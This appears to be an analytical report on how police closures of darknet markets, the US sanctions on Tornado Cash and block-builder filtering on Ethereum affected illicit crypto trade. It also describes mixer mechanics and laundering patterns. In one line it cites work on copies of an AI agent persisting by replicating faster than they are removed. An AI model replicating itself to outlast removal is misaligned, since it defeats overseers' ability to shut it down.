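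Such a lasting loss is possible, but the data can't establish it. The study grouped its observations by month, and Evolution closed only four months after Onymous, which left little time to see whether growth had sped up. Some of the missing vendors may also have returned under new names.

Evolution's closure was an exit scam, in which administrators shut a market and steal the money held in escrow. The number of vendors fell by 910 afterwards, a larger drop than the one that followed a police operation in 17 countries. Evolution was the largest market at the time, which probably explains much of the difference. Of the 24 closures that ElBahrawy and colleagues studied, 12 were exit scams, nine were police raids and three were voluntary. They pooled all of these when they measured recovery, so their average is weak evidence about raids in particular.

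Exit scams complicate the case for takedowns, since the administrators of a market that police close might have cheated their customers and disappeared a few months later anyway. But the threat of a raid also gives administrators a reason to leave early with whatever they can take, so a study that counts every exit scam as unrelated to policing would understate the effect of policing.

Raids can also attract customers. Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite work by the sociologist Isak Ladegaard that linked news coverage of the Silk Road cases to higher sales afterwards. On the evidence up to 2019, police closed markets more slowly than the trade could replace them. The number of active markets stayed fairly stable from 2014, and weekly trade volume grew until late 2018. Qu and colleagues describe the same condition for copies of an AI agent, which persist if they can be replaced faster than they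 are removed.

### Hydra's closure lasted longer

Hydra's closure had a more lasting effect. The total daily revenue of darknet markets fell 89 percent, from $4.2 million just before the closure to $447,000 immediately after, according to Chainalysis figures in CoinDesk (2023). Annual revenue halved from $2.6 billion in 2021 to $1.3 billion in 2022. The Record reports in *Darknet market revenue plummeted to $1.3 billion in 2022* that Chainalysis attributed much of this decline to Hydra's closure.

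The annual figures can both overstate and understate the effect of the closure. Revenue of $2.6 billion in 2021 is $7.1 million a day, so if the figures count the same markets, trade had already fallen by about 40 percent before German police acted. But the 2022 total includes three months when Hydra was still operating, which makes the recovery look better than it was. If all markets together took between $4.2 million and $7.1 million a day until the closure, they would have averaged between $2.3 million and $3.3 million a day over the following nine months, or 55 to 80 percent of the level just before the raid. Trade therefore recovered more slowly than after Silk Road, but still substantially.

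New markets competed for Hydra's customers, and some reportedly hired hackers to knock each other offline. TRM Labs' *Eight Months After Hydra Shutdown* concluded that the markets had recovered by the end of 2022. By March 2023 the largest successor, Mega, was taking in nearly $40 million a month, according to Flashpoint's *Crypto Cashouts and Closures*. Flashpoint also found that many Russian vendors had opened their own shops, including automated ones on Telegram. Figures for darknet markets alone would exclude those sales and make the closure look more effective than it was.

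Hydra's dominance may explain why recovery took longer. ElBahrawy and colleagues found that users usually moved to a large existing market, and that users of English-language markets tended to avoid the Russian ones, probably because of language and geography. After Hydra closed, its users had no comparable Russian-language market to go to. But Silk Road had also been dominant, and recovery after its closure took less than four months. Hydra's daily revenue was at least ten times Silk Road's, so its successors had to grow much further to replace it.

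The interruption affected some drug users. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that charities were able to contact people who had not known about their services, and that one former Hydra customer had joined a recovery programme on a friend's recommendation. These are individual cases, but sales figures do not measure such outcomes.

Trade has also continued through the latest closures. Abacus, a large Western market, shut in July 2025, a month after police closed Archetyp, and vendors moved to TorZon, according to Chainalysis findings republished by MEXC. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports a TRM Labs estimate that cryptocurrency flows related to darknet markets rose by 20 percent over 2025. We can't tell from this estimate how much they would have grown had Archetyp stayed open.

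### Hansa and the attack on trust

The Dutch police ran Hansa in secret to damage users' trust in darknet markets, which a new website can't easily replace. A buyer sends money and often a home address to a stranger, relying on the vendor's reviews and the market's administrators. If the administrators might be police officers, moving to another market doesn't restore that trust.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh tested the effect on Dream Market, where many users fled in the summer of 2017. Its forum had been gaining about 20 users a day. From July it gained more than 60, and membership nearly doubled to almost 20,000 by September. Van Wegberg and Verburgh then searched other markets for the usernames and PGP keys of the 220 vendors who joined in July and August.

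The researchers traced 131 of the 220 vendors to AlphaBay, Hansa or both. About half of the 220 came from AlphaBay alone (the paper's text gives 40 percent, but its chart and the total of 131 imply 50), 2 percent from Hansa alone and 8 percent from both. The remaining 40 percent had no visible history. Two-thirds of the traced vendors had kept both their name and their key, while the rest had changed one or both. After the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, the number of vendors without a history kept rising, while the number arriving from Hansa stopped growing.

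Van Wegberg and Verburgh read this as a sign that many Hansa vendors had abandoned their old identities. If so, the operation hurt successful vendors, who lost the reviews that attracted their customers. Soska and Christin had found that the top 1 percent of sellers made 51.5 percent of all sales, while about 70 percent never sold more than $1,000 worth of goods. Starting again would therefore hurt mainly the few vendors who made most of the sales.

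The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Two percent of 220 is only about four vendors, and Hansa was a small market, with about a ninth of AlphaBay's lifetime transaction volume by ElBahrawy and colleagues' figures. If Hansa's vendors had migrated to Dream at the same rate as AlphaBay's, and their numbers were in proportion to volume, about 12 would have appeared. The gap between four and 12 could easily come from differences in vendor size or from chance. Some of the vendors without a history may also have been genuine newcomers who saw an opening. The study ended in early September, and Grams, the search engine it used to trace vendors, closed that December, so nobody can repeat the test in the same way.

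Rumours that police controlled Dream as well frightened vendors and buyers at the time, according to Elad Ben-Meir of the security company Cyberint, cited in IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost*. Dream still became the leading market and stayed open until its administrators closed it in 2019.

Ordinary closures can also reduce traders' confidence. After the Silk Road closure, Onymous and two large thefts, cannabis rose to as much as half of all sales, and the mix of drugs took two to three months to return to normal. Soska and Christin suggest that vendors and buyers preferred a drug with lighter penalties while the risk seemed high. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that buyers also concentrated their purchases on fewer dealers after Onymous.

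Waldner and Moeller's *Collective Displacement of Regional Cryptomarket Vendors*, a study of the closure of the market Flugsvamp 3.0, argues that popular vendors have more reason to move at once because they lose more revenue by waiting, while less popular vendors can wait to see what others do. This fits ElBahrawy and colleagues' finding that the most active users migrate. It also suggests that police have only a short time to exploit confusion among the most popular vendors.

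Besides causing fear, the Hansa operation gave police evidence, including delivery addresses for many orders, which they passed to Europol, the European Union's police agency. Studies of sales volume do not measure this benefit, nor would they measure the TorNado arrests, which came months or years after the markets had closed.

### OpenBazaar, a market without a server

According to Arps and Christin, programmers conceived OpenBazaar in 2014 as a response to the seizure of Silk Road. It had no central server that could be seized. Each participant ran the software on their own computer, and buyers and sellers connected directly, which spread the hosting costs across the network. In *Introducing OB1*, Union Square Ventures presented this as a way to run a marketplace in which no central company could charge rent.

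Fortune's *OpenBazaar could be America's most dangerous tech startup* (2015) reported the argument that police could not stop a criminal on OpenBazaar without shutting down every computer in the network. OpenBazaar's developers soon moved away from the darknet trade and promoted the software for ordinary commerce. OB1, the company that developed it, also ran the default search engine and filtered narcotics out of the results, which could make the listings harder to find but could not stop vendors from posting them.

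Police had not seized OpenBazaar when it lost the support of its main backer, OB1, which had run out of money. OB1 had raised $9.25 million from investors since 2015 and had spent nearly all of it by September 2020, when the project began to rely on donations. On 4 January 2021, OB1 announced that it would stop supporting the marketplace's wallets, search engine and website.

OpenBazaar's software was open source, so anyone could have taken it over, but it needed people to maintain the program, pay for the services around it and attract customers. Darknet markets with central servers have the same needs and also risk being raided, but their operators can fund the work from commissions on a large volume of trade. OpenBazaar charged no such commission, and after seven years it had not found another way to pay for its upkeep.

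## The Tornado Cash sanctions: what transaction records show about use

Tornado Cash needs less support than OpenBazaar did, since its contracts require no maintenance and its users pay the running costs. The US government sanctioned the mixer in August 2022 and lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Ethereum's public ledger holds every deposit and withdrawal from before, during and after the sanctions, so researchers can follow the mixer's use in much more detail than a darknet market's, though the ledger contains addresses rather than names.

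### How the mixer works

Tornado Cash has separate pools for deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether (ETH), and others for a few more tokens. Everyone in a pool deposits and withdraws the same amount, so the sums give nobody away. Someone who wants to move 1 ETH privately goes through these steps:

1. Her software generates a long random secret, the "note", and calculates a fingerprint of it. Nobody can work out the note from the fingerprint.
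2. She sends 1 ETH and the fingerprint to the pool's contract, which adds the fingerprint to a public list of deposits.
3. Hours or months later, her software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she knows the note behind one of the listed fingerprints without revealing which one. It also supplies a second number derived from the note. The contract stores this number and rejects any later withdrawal that repeats it, so she can't withdraw twice.
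4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ETH to the address she has named, ideally a new one with no history.

A relayer can submit the withdrawal for her. In an example from *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025), the relayer keeps 0.02 ETH and the new address receives 0.98 ETH. The relayer sees the proof but not the deposit, so it cannot link the two addresses either.

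Outsiders can still try to match a withdrawal to its deposit, and this is easy when a user withdraws minutes after depositing or to an address she has used before. Otherwise her privacy depends on how many deposits remain in the same pool and how many different people made them. If one person made 900 of 1,000 deposits, and observers can recognise that person's withdrawals, everyone else is hidden among only 100 deposits.

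At first the developers held an operator key that let them replace the program that checks the proofs. In May 2020, after more than 1,100 volunteers had helped generate the random numbers the proof system relies on, the developers installed a final version of the program and transferred the operator role to an address for which nobody has a key. That made the ETH pools immutable. Holders of the project's token, TORN, vote on other matters. In May 2023 an attacker gained control of those votes, and TORN's price fell by 40 percent, according to Brownworth and colleagues, but the attacker could not control the pools.

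### 957 days on the sanctions list

On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury put the website and contract addresses of the mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans and anyone in the United States from dealing with them. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the Treasury said the mixer had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korea's Lazarus Group. That total is close to the $7.6 billion that the analysis company Chainalysis, according to Blockworks, calculated the mixer had ever received. Much of that money was probably legitimate. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites an estimate by Nadler and Schär that about 70 percent of the volume before the sanctions was not illicit.

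Within days of the sanctions, the main websites went offline, Dutch police arrested a developer in Amsterdam, and companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked access to the mixer. Major wallets disabled its front end or displayed warnings, and some exchanges began blocking transactions involving the listed addresses. In August 2023 US prosecutors charged two of the founders, and the Treasury sanctioned one of them personally. An appeals court ruled against the listing in November 2024, and the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025.

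The listing also affected people who had never used the mixer. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan et al., 2025) found that in the first 48 hours, unknown users withdrew 12 ETH in small amounts to other people's addresses, including those of large exchanges and the Ethereum Foundation. Together, these addresses held more than nine million ETH. Services that refused anyone with money from Tornado Cash, such as the website of the lender Aave, then blocked some innocent recipients.

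The pools kept running, but many withdrawal relayers stopped. According to *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an audit of the mixer's full history by the blockchain data company Bitquery, three of the largest relayers sent their last transaction within days of the announcement, and seven of the ten largest never returned. Relayers are easier to stop than contracts because they are people or companies with something to lose. Enough relayers remained for the service to continue, and some block producers kept including its transactions.

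### How far use fell

Brownworth and colleagues, whose study the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published, counted the deposits and withdrawals in the four ETH pools from January 2020 to December 2023. They then compared weekly averages before and after the announcement:

| Weekly average | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
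| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | 76% |
| New withdrawal addresses | 439 | 163 | 63% |

The fall affected pools of every size. It was sudden, and the price of TORN had been rising until the day before, so traders apparently did not expect the sanctions.

Other estimates of the fall range from 68 percent to over 90 percent, mainly because they cover different periods. Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds* reported Chainalysis's finding that the value of inflows fell 68 percent in the first 30 days. Liu and colleagues compared the whole sanctions period with the 966 days before it and found that deposits, measured in ETH, fell by 71 percent. Use had been growing, and the second quarter of 2022 was the busiest up to then, so comparisons with the last months before the sanctions give larger falls. Bitquery found that nine in ten deposits had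 stopped within two months. TRM Labs' *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions* reported an 85 percent fall in dollar inflows, from $2.8 billion in February to July 2022 to $425 million in the same months of 2023. Ether was about a fifth cheaper by then, which accounts for a small part of that fall.

Cryptocurrency markets slumped in 2022, so use of Tornado Cash might have fallen even without the sanctions. According to TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover*, mixers on all blockchains took in more than $3 billion a quarter in 2021 and about $1 billion a quarter for much of 2023 and 2024. Tornado Cash's share dropped from about half before the sanctions to 16 percent at the end of 2022. If its inflows went from half of $3 billion to 16 percent of $1 billion, they fell by almost 90 percent, while other mixers' inflows fell by about 45 percent. The sanctions therefore probably caused much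 of the decline. This comparison is rough, because the sanctions may also have frightened people away from other mixers or sent new customers to them.

A before-and-after comparison can't show which part of the government's action worked, because the listing, the loss of the website, the arrest and the blocking by wallets and exchanges all came at nearly the same time. Cristodaro and colleagues also studied copies of the mixer on BNB Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to American companies. Activity on both fell by more than 90 percent within a month, as it did on Ethereum. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest this happened because wallets use the same compliance software on every network. The mixer's website also served all three, so its closure would have affected them all.

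Bitquery found that the pools for USDC and USDT, two stablecoins whose issuers can freeze them, received no deposits for two years. The pools for ETH, which nobody can freeze, kept about a quarter of their earlier deposits. The stablecoin pools had always been small, but the difference suggests that users responded to the risk of losing their money as well as the risk of prosecution.

None of these figures measures how well Americans obeyed the law. Brownworth and colleagues could not determine users' nationality, and most of the prohibitions did not apply to foreigners. A 74 percent fall in deposits could mean that Americans had made 74 percent of them and all stopped, or that many foreigners stopped while some Americans carried on.

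### Did the pools recover?

Brownworth and colleagues argue that the mixer remained viable because the balances in most of its pools recovered. They estimated the change in each pool's average balance after the sanctions announcement. The 0.1 ETH pool gained 154 ETH, the 1 ETH pool 575 and the 10 ETH pool 1,627, but the 100 ETH pool lost 4,314. The mixer as a whole therefore held 1,958 ETH less, a drop of about 2 percent from its average total before the sanctions.

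Even this small loss overstates the recovery, because the earlier average includes the first months of 2020, when the pools were nearly empty. Bitquery's figures show the mixer's balance falling from 213,623 ETH at the end of June 2022 to 87,962 three months later, then rising to 128,167 by the end of 2023, still 40 percent below the level just before the sanctions. The analysis company Arkham gave a similar figure of about 118,300 ETH in autumn 2023, reported in International Business Times' *Tornado Cash Remains The Largest Crypto Mixer On Ethereum*.

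For privacy, the number of waiting deposits matters more than their total value. By this measure the pools held up better, with an average of 1,537 more deposits in the smallest pool than before and only 43 fewer in the largest. But a waiting deposit may not add privacy if its owner has lost the note or also owns many of the others. With fewer people depositing and withdrawing each week, an observer who matches deposits to withdrawals by timing also has fewer candidates. Brownworth and colleagues accept that the drop in new users made the service less private.

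The steady balances also mean that the sanctions did not trap anyone's money in the ETH pools. According to Liu and colleagues, people made more withdrawals on the day of the announcement than on any other day of the sanctions period, and they withdrew more ETH than they deposited over the following two and a half years.

### Use after the delisting

The delisting provides a second test because it changed the law without changing the code. Cristodaro and colleagues, whose data run to 19 June 2025, concluded that use barely responded. They mention a limited, partial recovery in their abstract, but in their analysis they found "no observable resurgence" on any of the three networks and stated that balances kept falling. They attributed this to lasting damage to users' confidence.

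That conclusion conflicts with their own totals for Ethereum. They counted 201,751 deposits in the ETH pools up to 19 June. Bitquery counted 193,617 up to the end of March, which leaves about 8,100 for the next 80 days, or 710 a week. Deposits had averaged about 340 a week in the first quarter, so the rate had roughly doubled. Their totals also imply a balance of about 148,000 ETH in June, slightly more than Bitquery's figure for March. No similar check exists for BNB Chain and Polygon, where use may well have stayed low.

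With another year of data, the return to Ethereum is clear. These are Bitquery's figures for the four ETH pools:

| Quarter | Deposits | ETH deposited | ETH held at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022, last full quarter before the sanctions | 22,498 | 609,614 | 213,623 |
| October–December 2022, first full quarter after | 3,004 | 63,200 | 100,862 |
| January–March 2025, delisting on 21 March | 4,398 | 61,573 | 146,048 |
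| April–June 2025 | 9,520 | 195,035 | 153,816 |
| October–December 2025 | 17,488 | 323,238 | 316,375 |
| April–June 2026 | 13,260 | 174,869 | 232,024 |

Tornado Cash had its busiest month ever in July 2026, with 11,419 deposits, and by 12 August it held 273,302 ETH, more than at any time before the sanctions. Deposits in the first half of 2026 were worth about $740 million. TRM Labs independently counted over $700 million up to June. It also found that Tornado Cash was still the largest mixer on Ethereum-based networks, with just over 20 percent of all mixing.

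The timing suggests that the formal listing mattered a great deal. Deposits hardly changed after the appeals court's ruling in November 2024, but they rose by 69 percent in April 2025, the first full month after the Treasury removed the mixer from its sanctions list. The number of depositing addresses more than doubled. Prosecutors were still pursuing the developers, so returning users were apparently less concerned about the developers' legal trouble than about whether they could legally use the mixer or whether an exchange would accept their money afterwards.

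But the recovery was smaller than the record number of deposits suggests. In July 2026, 65 percent of deposits went into the 0.1 ETH pool and accounted for only 0.6 percent of the money. Ethereum had roughly doubled in size since 2022, and the mixer's share of its transactions was still a third below the old peak. The number of depositors, as far as addresses can show, was also a third below its old peak.

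The hundred largest depositing addresses supplied 24 percent of the ETH deposited in Tornado Cash before the sanctions and 42 percent after the delisting. The mixer received its largest daily total, 106,940 ETH, on 5 November 2025. Sixteen new addresses began depositing that night within three hours of each other, each funded by a single other address. Three of them deposited exactly 5,200 ETH each. One person or group probably controlled all sixteen, in which case their deposits added much less privacy than the same number from unrelated users would have.

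Relaying has also become more concentrated. The number of relayers fell from 3,114 before the sanctions to 1,619 after the delisting, and the twenty busiest now handle 81 percent of relayed withdrawals, up from 60 percent. A government that tried again to deter relayers would have far fewer to find.

### Where other users went

Wu and Bear found that the combined daily transactions of several privacy services on Ethereum fell by 48 percent after the sanctions, while Tornado Cash's own fell much further. Other services therefore took up only some of the lost activity, at least on Ethereum's main network. Some users may have moved to Bitcoin mixers or to Layer 2 networks, which process transactions outside Ethereum's main chain and handled nearly half of mixer activity by 2025. Others may have swapped their coins privately, which no public record would show.

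Railgun gained the most, with its share of these transactions rising from 13 percent in 2022 to about 70 percent in 2025. Since May 2023 it has checked incoming deposits against lists of addresses linked to thefts, scams and sanctions, and refused those that match. Privacy Pools, which launched in March 2025, accepts every deposit but makes users prove on withdrawal that their money came from an approved group. For a government that wants to stop money laundering without banning privacy, a move to such services is closer to success than a move to an exact copy of Tornado Cash would have been. Both services rely on outside companies to maintain the lists, which can make mistakes or be slow to spot a theft.

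Wu and Bear also found that the share of Tornado Cash depositors who had received their ether from a known exchange fell from about 14 percent before the sanctions to under 3 percent afterwards. They conclude that law-abiding users left and those who remained were better at hiding. The share would also have fallen if some of the same people had started moving their money through an extra address first, so that the exchange would not see where it went. Both probably happened, but the figures can't show how much each contributed.

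### Did illicit users stop?

TRM Labs estimated that illicit inflows fell by 77 percent in the year after the sanctions, while total inflows fell slightly more. It reported that the illicit share of the mixer's volume nearly doubled, although the two declines imply that it rose by only about half. Deterrence may not explain all of the fall in illicit inflows. The months before the sanctions included the theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge, a service for moving tokens between networks, and the thieves sent hundreds of millions of dollars of it through Tornado Cash. Chainalysis traced 65.7 percent of the stolen money that entered the mixer in the 60 days before the sanctions to another theft, from the Harmony bridge. Without new thefts of that size, illicit deposits would have fallen even if there had been no sanctions.

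Liu and colleagues concluded that the sanctions did not deter attackers. They examined 80 attacks on Ethereum services during the sanctions, each with losses above $100,000. The attackers were laundering the money in 60 of these, and in 47 of the 60 (78 percent) they mainly used Tornado Cash. Many thieves therefore ignored the sanctions, but the study has no comparable figure for earlier attacks, so it is unclear whether the share fell, which would suggest some deterrence.

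Fraudsters also used the mixer. In address poisoning, a scammer sends a victim a tiny or worthless payment from an address that resembles one the victim often pays, hoping the victim will later copy the scammer's address by mistake. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) traced 17,567 ETH, worth $38 million, from such scams into Tornado Cash between November 2022 and May 2025, when the sanctions were in force for most of the period.

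As ordinary users left, individual thieves accounted for a larger share of the remaining deposits. Liu and colleagues found that on each of the three days with the largest deposits under the sanctions, money from a single bridge theft made up 77 to 99.5 percent of the ETH deposited. Such a thief is mixing his money mostly with his own, unless he can wait for other people's deposits. TRM Labs reports that it traced money from one of these thefts, the attack on the Nomad bridge, to a standard suitable for court.

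North Korea's hackers, the most prominent target of the sanctions, left Tornado Cash for a time. TRM Labs reported that they had laundered roughly $1 billion through it before August 2022, and found in 2023 that they had "largely abandoned" it for Bitcoin mixers such as Sinbad. Sinbad had an operator, and in November 2023 the Treasury sanctioned the mixer and police took it down.

Four months later, in March 2024, the hackers returned to Tornado Cash. The analysis company Elliptic identified more than $23 million from thefts at the exchange HTX and its HECO bridge entering the mixer that month, The Record reported. United Nations monitors put the month's total at $147.5 million, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. That would be more than a third of all the money that entered the ETH pools that quarter. Elliptic said the hackers returned because police had left few other large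 mixers in operation, according to Security Affairs.

The sanctions on Tornado Cash still had a year to run at that point, so the hackers, who already worked for a sanctioned government, faced the same threat of punishment as before, but they had fewer alternatives. The law probably deterred them less than it deterred ordinary users, but they needed a mixer with enough other money in it. By scaring away ordinary users, the sanctions may have made Tornado Cash less useful to the hackers, who had little choice but to use it after the loss of Sinbad.

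Mixers have since become only one of their methods. Wu and Bear report that by 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had largely switched to bridges and decentralised exchanges, which swap tokens through smart contracts. But according to BeInCrypto, an international monitoring report from October 2025 still listed Tornado Cash, along with Railgun, among the mixers that North Korea uses. Railgun's inclusion suggests that its screening does not catch everything.

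The attackers who took $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana network, in April 2026 used Tornado Cash before and after the theft. Drift blamed a North Korean group with "medium confidence", according to The Hacker News (2026), and TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* also attributed the theft to North Korea. The attackers began preparing on the blockchain three weeks before the theft by withdrawing 10 ETH from Tornado Cash. On 23 July they put $44 million into the mixer in under two hours, about three-quarters of that day's deposits by value, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says*.

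## Did block producers comply? Measurements from Ethereum and from China's mining ban

Every Tornado Cash deposit and withdrawal had to get into a block, and several of the largest producers of Ethereum's blocks are American companies. The US Treasury never made clear whether its August 2022 sanctions required them to exclude the mixer's transactions. Some excluded them immediately and others never did, while most large builders changed their policy a year later. China took a much blunter approach to Bitcoin in 2021, when it ordered miners to shut down.

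### How to tell who is filtering

A block doesn't record the transactions its builder left out, so researchers have to infer exclusion. In *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues listed 273,403 Tornado Cash deposits and withdrawals from January 2021 to mid-November 2022 and the blocks that contained them. They then identified each block's proposer, its builder and the relay that delivered it, and compared how often each participant's blocks contained Tornado Cash transactions.

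Relays publicly identify the builder of every block they deliver, but only by a cryptographic key. In *SoK*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues traced 97 keys to 34 builders using relays' lists of approved builders, the builders' own announcements, and slogans that some builders write into a spare field of their blocks.

A participant whose blocks contained no Tornado Cash deposits or withdrawals may have had none to include. Wahrstätter and colleagues counted 1,630 of these transactions in October 2022, about one for every 140 blocks. Even without filtering, a validator who proposed 100 blocks that month had roughly an even chance of including none. Chance is a poor explanation for large validators. Bitcoin Suisse proposed 9,274 blocks in the two months after the switch to proof of stake and built nearly all of them itself, and none contained these transactions. Lido, the largest group of validators,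 proposed 119,068 blocks, of which 507 contained them. At that rate, Bitcoin Suisse would have proposed about 40 such blocks.

Figment, another staking company, also had none in 8,400 blocks, but outside builders supplied 97 percent of its blocks through relays that filtered. Figment may have chosen those relays because they filtered or because they were popular, and the blocks would look the same either way.

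The result also depends on what counts as a sanctioned transaction. Wahrstätter and colleagues counted only deposits to and withdrawals from the mixer's pools, and found none in the 203,971 blocks delivered by Flashbots, which ran the largest relay. In *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation*, Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2023) counted transfers of ether or major tokens to or from any address on the sanctions list. They followed the relays until March 2023 and found 1,451 Flashbots blocks containing such transfers.

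### Delays in the first months

Exclusion of Tornado Cash transactions began while Ethereum still ran on proof of work. Before the sanctions, Ethermine, a mining pool with 22 percent of the network's computing power, produced about 203 of the 608 blocks a day that contained such transactions. Afterward it produced about 21. Use of the mixer had also fallen sharply, so Wahrstätter and colleagues compared Ethermine with other large miners, whose output of these blocks fell by 50 to 65 percent. The same fall would have left Ethermine with 71 to 102 a day, so exclusion seems to have cut its number by a further 70 to 80 percent. None of the other large miners stopped producing such blocks entirely.

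Five weeks after the sanctions, Ethereum's switch to proof of stake gave builders and relays most of the control over which transactions entered blocks. They could still exclude transactions because they can see a block's contents. Supporters of the switch had expected it to make exclusion harder because validators cannot. Over the first two months, 46 percent of blocks came through Flashbots' relay, which refused blocks with Tornado Cash transactions. Heimbach and colleagues found that sanctioned transactions were twice as likely to appear in blocks that validators built themselves as in blocks from builders.

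Some companies offered relays both with and without filtering. bloXroute ran a "regulated" relay that filtered and a "max profit" relay that at first did not, and validators could connect to either.

Tornado Cash users had to wait a little longer. Yang and colleagues measured how long each transaction took to get from the public waiting area into a block. From mid-September to the end of November 2022, the median wait was 14.93 seconds for sanctioned transactions and 8.87 seconds for others, a difference of about half the time between two blocks. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that the average wait for Tornado Cash transactions rose from 15.8 seconds in August to 29.3 in November. Exclusion from 46 percent of blocks should add about 10 seconds to the average wait, so the increase of 13.5 seconds is close to what partial filtering would produce.

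Filtering may not explain the whole increase, because Wahrstätter and colleagues found that ordinary transactions also took longer after the switch to proof of stake. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the two groups over the same weeks, but they did not adjust for other influences on waiting time, such as the tips users offered.

Wahrstätter and colleagues call deliberate delays of this kind weak censorship, and 46 percent of the network practised it. Nobody achieved strict censorship, their term for keeping the transactions off the chain altogether.

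Even relays that promised to filter let some transactions through. Yang and colleagues found that only Flashbots, of the four relays that claimed to comply, had let none through before November 2022. After the Treasury added new addresses to its sanctions list on 8 November, all four delivered blocks with transactions involving those addresses. Heimbach and colleagues report that Flashbots updated its own list two days later, but Yang and colleagues found that it delivered a transaction involving one of the new addresses on 29 November. Addresses that the Treasury added on 1 February 2023 were still missing from Flashbots' list three months later. A relay cannot reverse such a mistake once the block is on the chain.

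By March 2023, every relay that Heimbach and colleagues studied had delivered some blocks with sanctioned transactions, but the gaps in filtering were small. Such blocks made up 0.21 percent of those from Flashbots, which filtered, compared with more than 14 percent of those from Manifold, which did not.

### Why the share of "compliant" blocks rose and fell

Most news reports relied on MEV Watch, a website that campaigns against filtering and publishes the share of blocks that come from filtering relays. The Block's *At least 23% of Ethereum blocks are complying with US sanctions* gave an estimate soon after the switch to proof of stake. By mid-October 2022 the share had passed half, as Haig reported in *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*. It peaked at 79 percent late that year and dropped to about 70 percent within a month, according to Blockworks.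 The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* reported a much lower figure in 2023.

The early rise came from more validators signing up to relays, not from more of them deciding to obey the sanctions. They signed up because outside builders paid them more, and the dominant relay happened to filter. Heimbach and colleagues found that, among blocks that came through relays, filtering relays delivered more than 80 percent from the start. If those blocks made up 23 percent of all blocks, fewer than a third of all blocks were coming through relays at the time. By the end of November more than 90 percent were, according to Yang and colleagues.

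Filtering relays' share of relayed blocks fell to about 45 percent by March 2023, as validators gained alternatives. Three relays that do not filter, Ultra Sound, Agnostic Gnosis and Aestus, were absent from the data for autumn 2022 but appeared in it by March 2023.

When the share passed half in October 2022, Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of the blockchain company Gnosis, called it a "sad milestone". He warned that if validators who filtered also stopped voting for blocks that contained sanctioned transactions, their chain would eventually become the only one. He was right in theory, but many of the validators he was counting had merely connected to a popular relay and kept voting for everyone else's blocks.

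MEV Watch discloses the main limits of its number on its methodology page. It classifies relays by hand according to their stated policies, doesn't check what blocks contain, and leaves out blocks that validators build themselves. It also counts deliveries instead of blocks, and several relays often deliver the same block. On one day in August 2026 it counted 15,287 deliveries of about 6,500 blocks.

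According to the site, this double counting cancels out, but that is true only if blocks from filtering relays have as many deliveries as the rest. Suppose that 60 of 100 blocks each pass through three relays, one of which filters, while the other 40 each pass through a single neutral relay. Filtering relays then make 60 of the 220 deliveries, or 27 percent, even though they deliver 60 percent of the blocks.

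On that day in August 2026, almost a year and a half after the Treasury delisted Tornado Cash, relays that MEV Watch classes as filtering still made 39 percent of deliveries. About a third of those deliveries came from bloXroute's "max profit" relay, which began filtering in December 2023, according to Boss and Bodó's *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* (2025). The filtering probably has little to do with Tornado Cash any more, since a relay that follows the current sanctions list has no reason to refuse the mixer's transactions.

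### The court ruling of August 2023

The relays' share was falling, but builders would soon move in the opposite direction. Brownworth and colleagues followed twelve large builders that together produced about 79 percent of Ethereum's blocks between September 2022 and December 2023. The weekly share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions generally rose over that period, and they concluded that builders in aggregate were not excluding these transactions.

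That is true, but the total would have stayed about the same unless nearly every builder refused the transactions or users gave up. When one builder refuses a transaction, another includes it a few blocks later, so exclusion is visible only in the records of individual builders.

On 17 August 2023 a US court ruled that the Treasury could sanction smart contracts. Towards the end of the month, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions, though several had included them regularly until then. From then until early December, nearly all of the blocks with such transactions from the twelve builders in the study came from Titan Builder, which had made 10.6 percent of Ethereum's blocks since it started in February. The two percentages add up to almost 100, which leaves almost no room for blocks that validators built themselves, so the 89 percent probably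 refers only to blocks from the builders in the study.

To measure the effect of the ruling, Brownworth and colleagues compared the share of blocks with Tornado Cash transactions before and after it, allowing for a steady upward trend. They did this once for all the builders and once without Titan and Faith Builder, a smaller firm that also kept including the transactions for a time. The first and last rows below follow from their estimates:

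| | All builders | Without Titan and Faith |
|---|---|---|
| Share expected in mid-August 2023 from the earlier trend | 1.37% | 1.15% |
| Estimated change after the ruling, in percentage points | −0.18 | −0.79 |
| Standard error | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Fall relative to the trend | 13% | 68% |

The evidence of an effect across all builders is weak. The estimate is 1.7 times its standard error. If the ruling had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent cutoff for significance. Without Titan and Faith, the estimate is almost seven times its standard error, which chance can't plausibly explain.

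The two results differ so much because Titan and Faith included the transactions that the other builders had dropped. Excluding Titan and Faith from the calculation removes the blocks containing those transactions. The second column therefore measures how far the other builders changed their behaviour, and the first measures how much that affected the chain.

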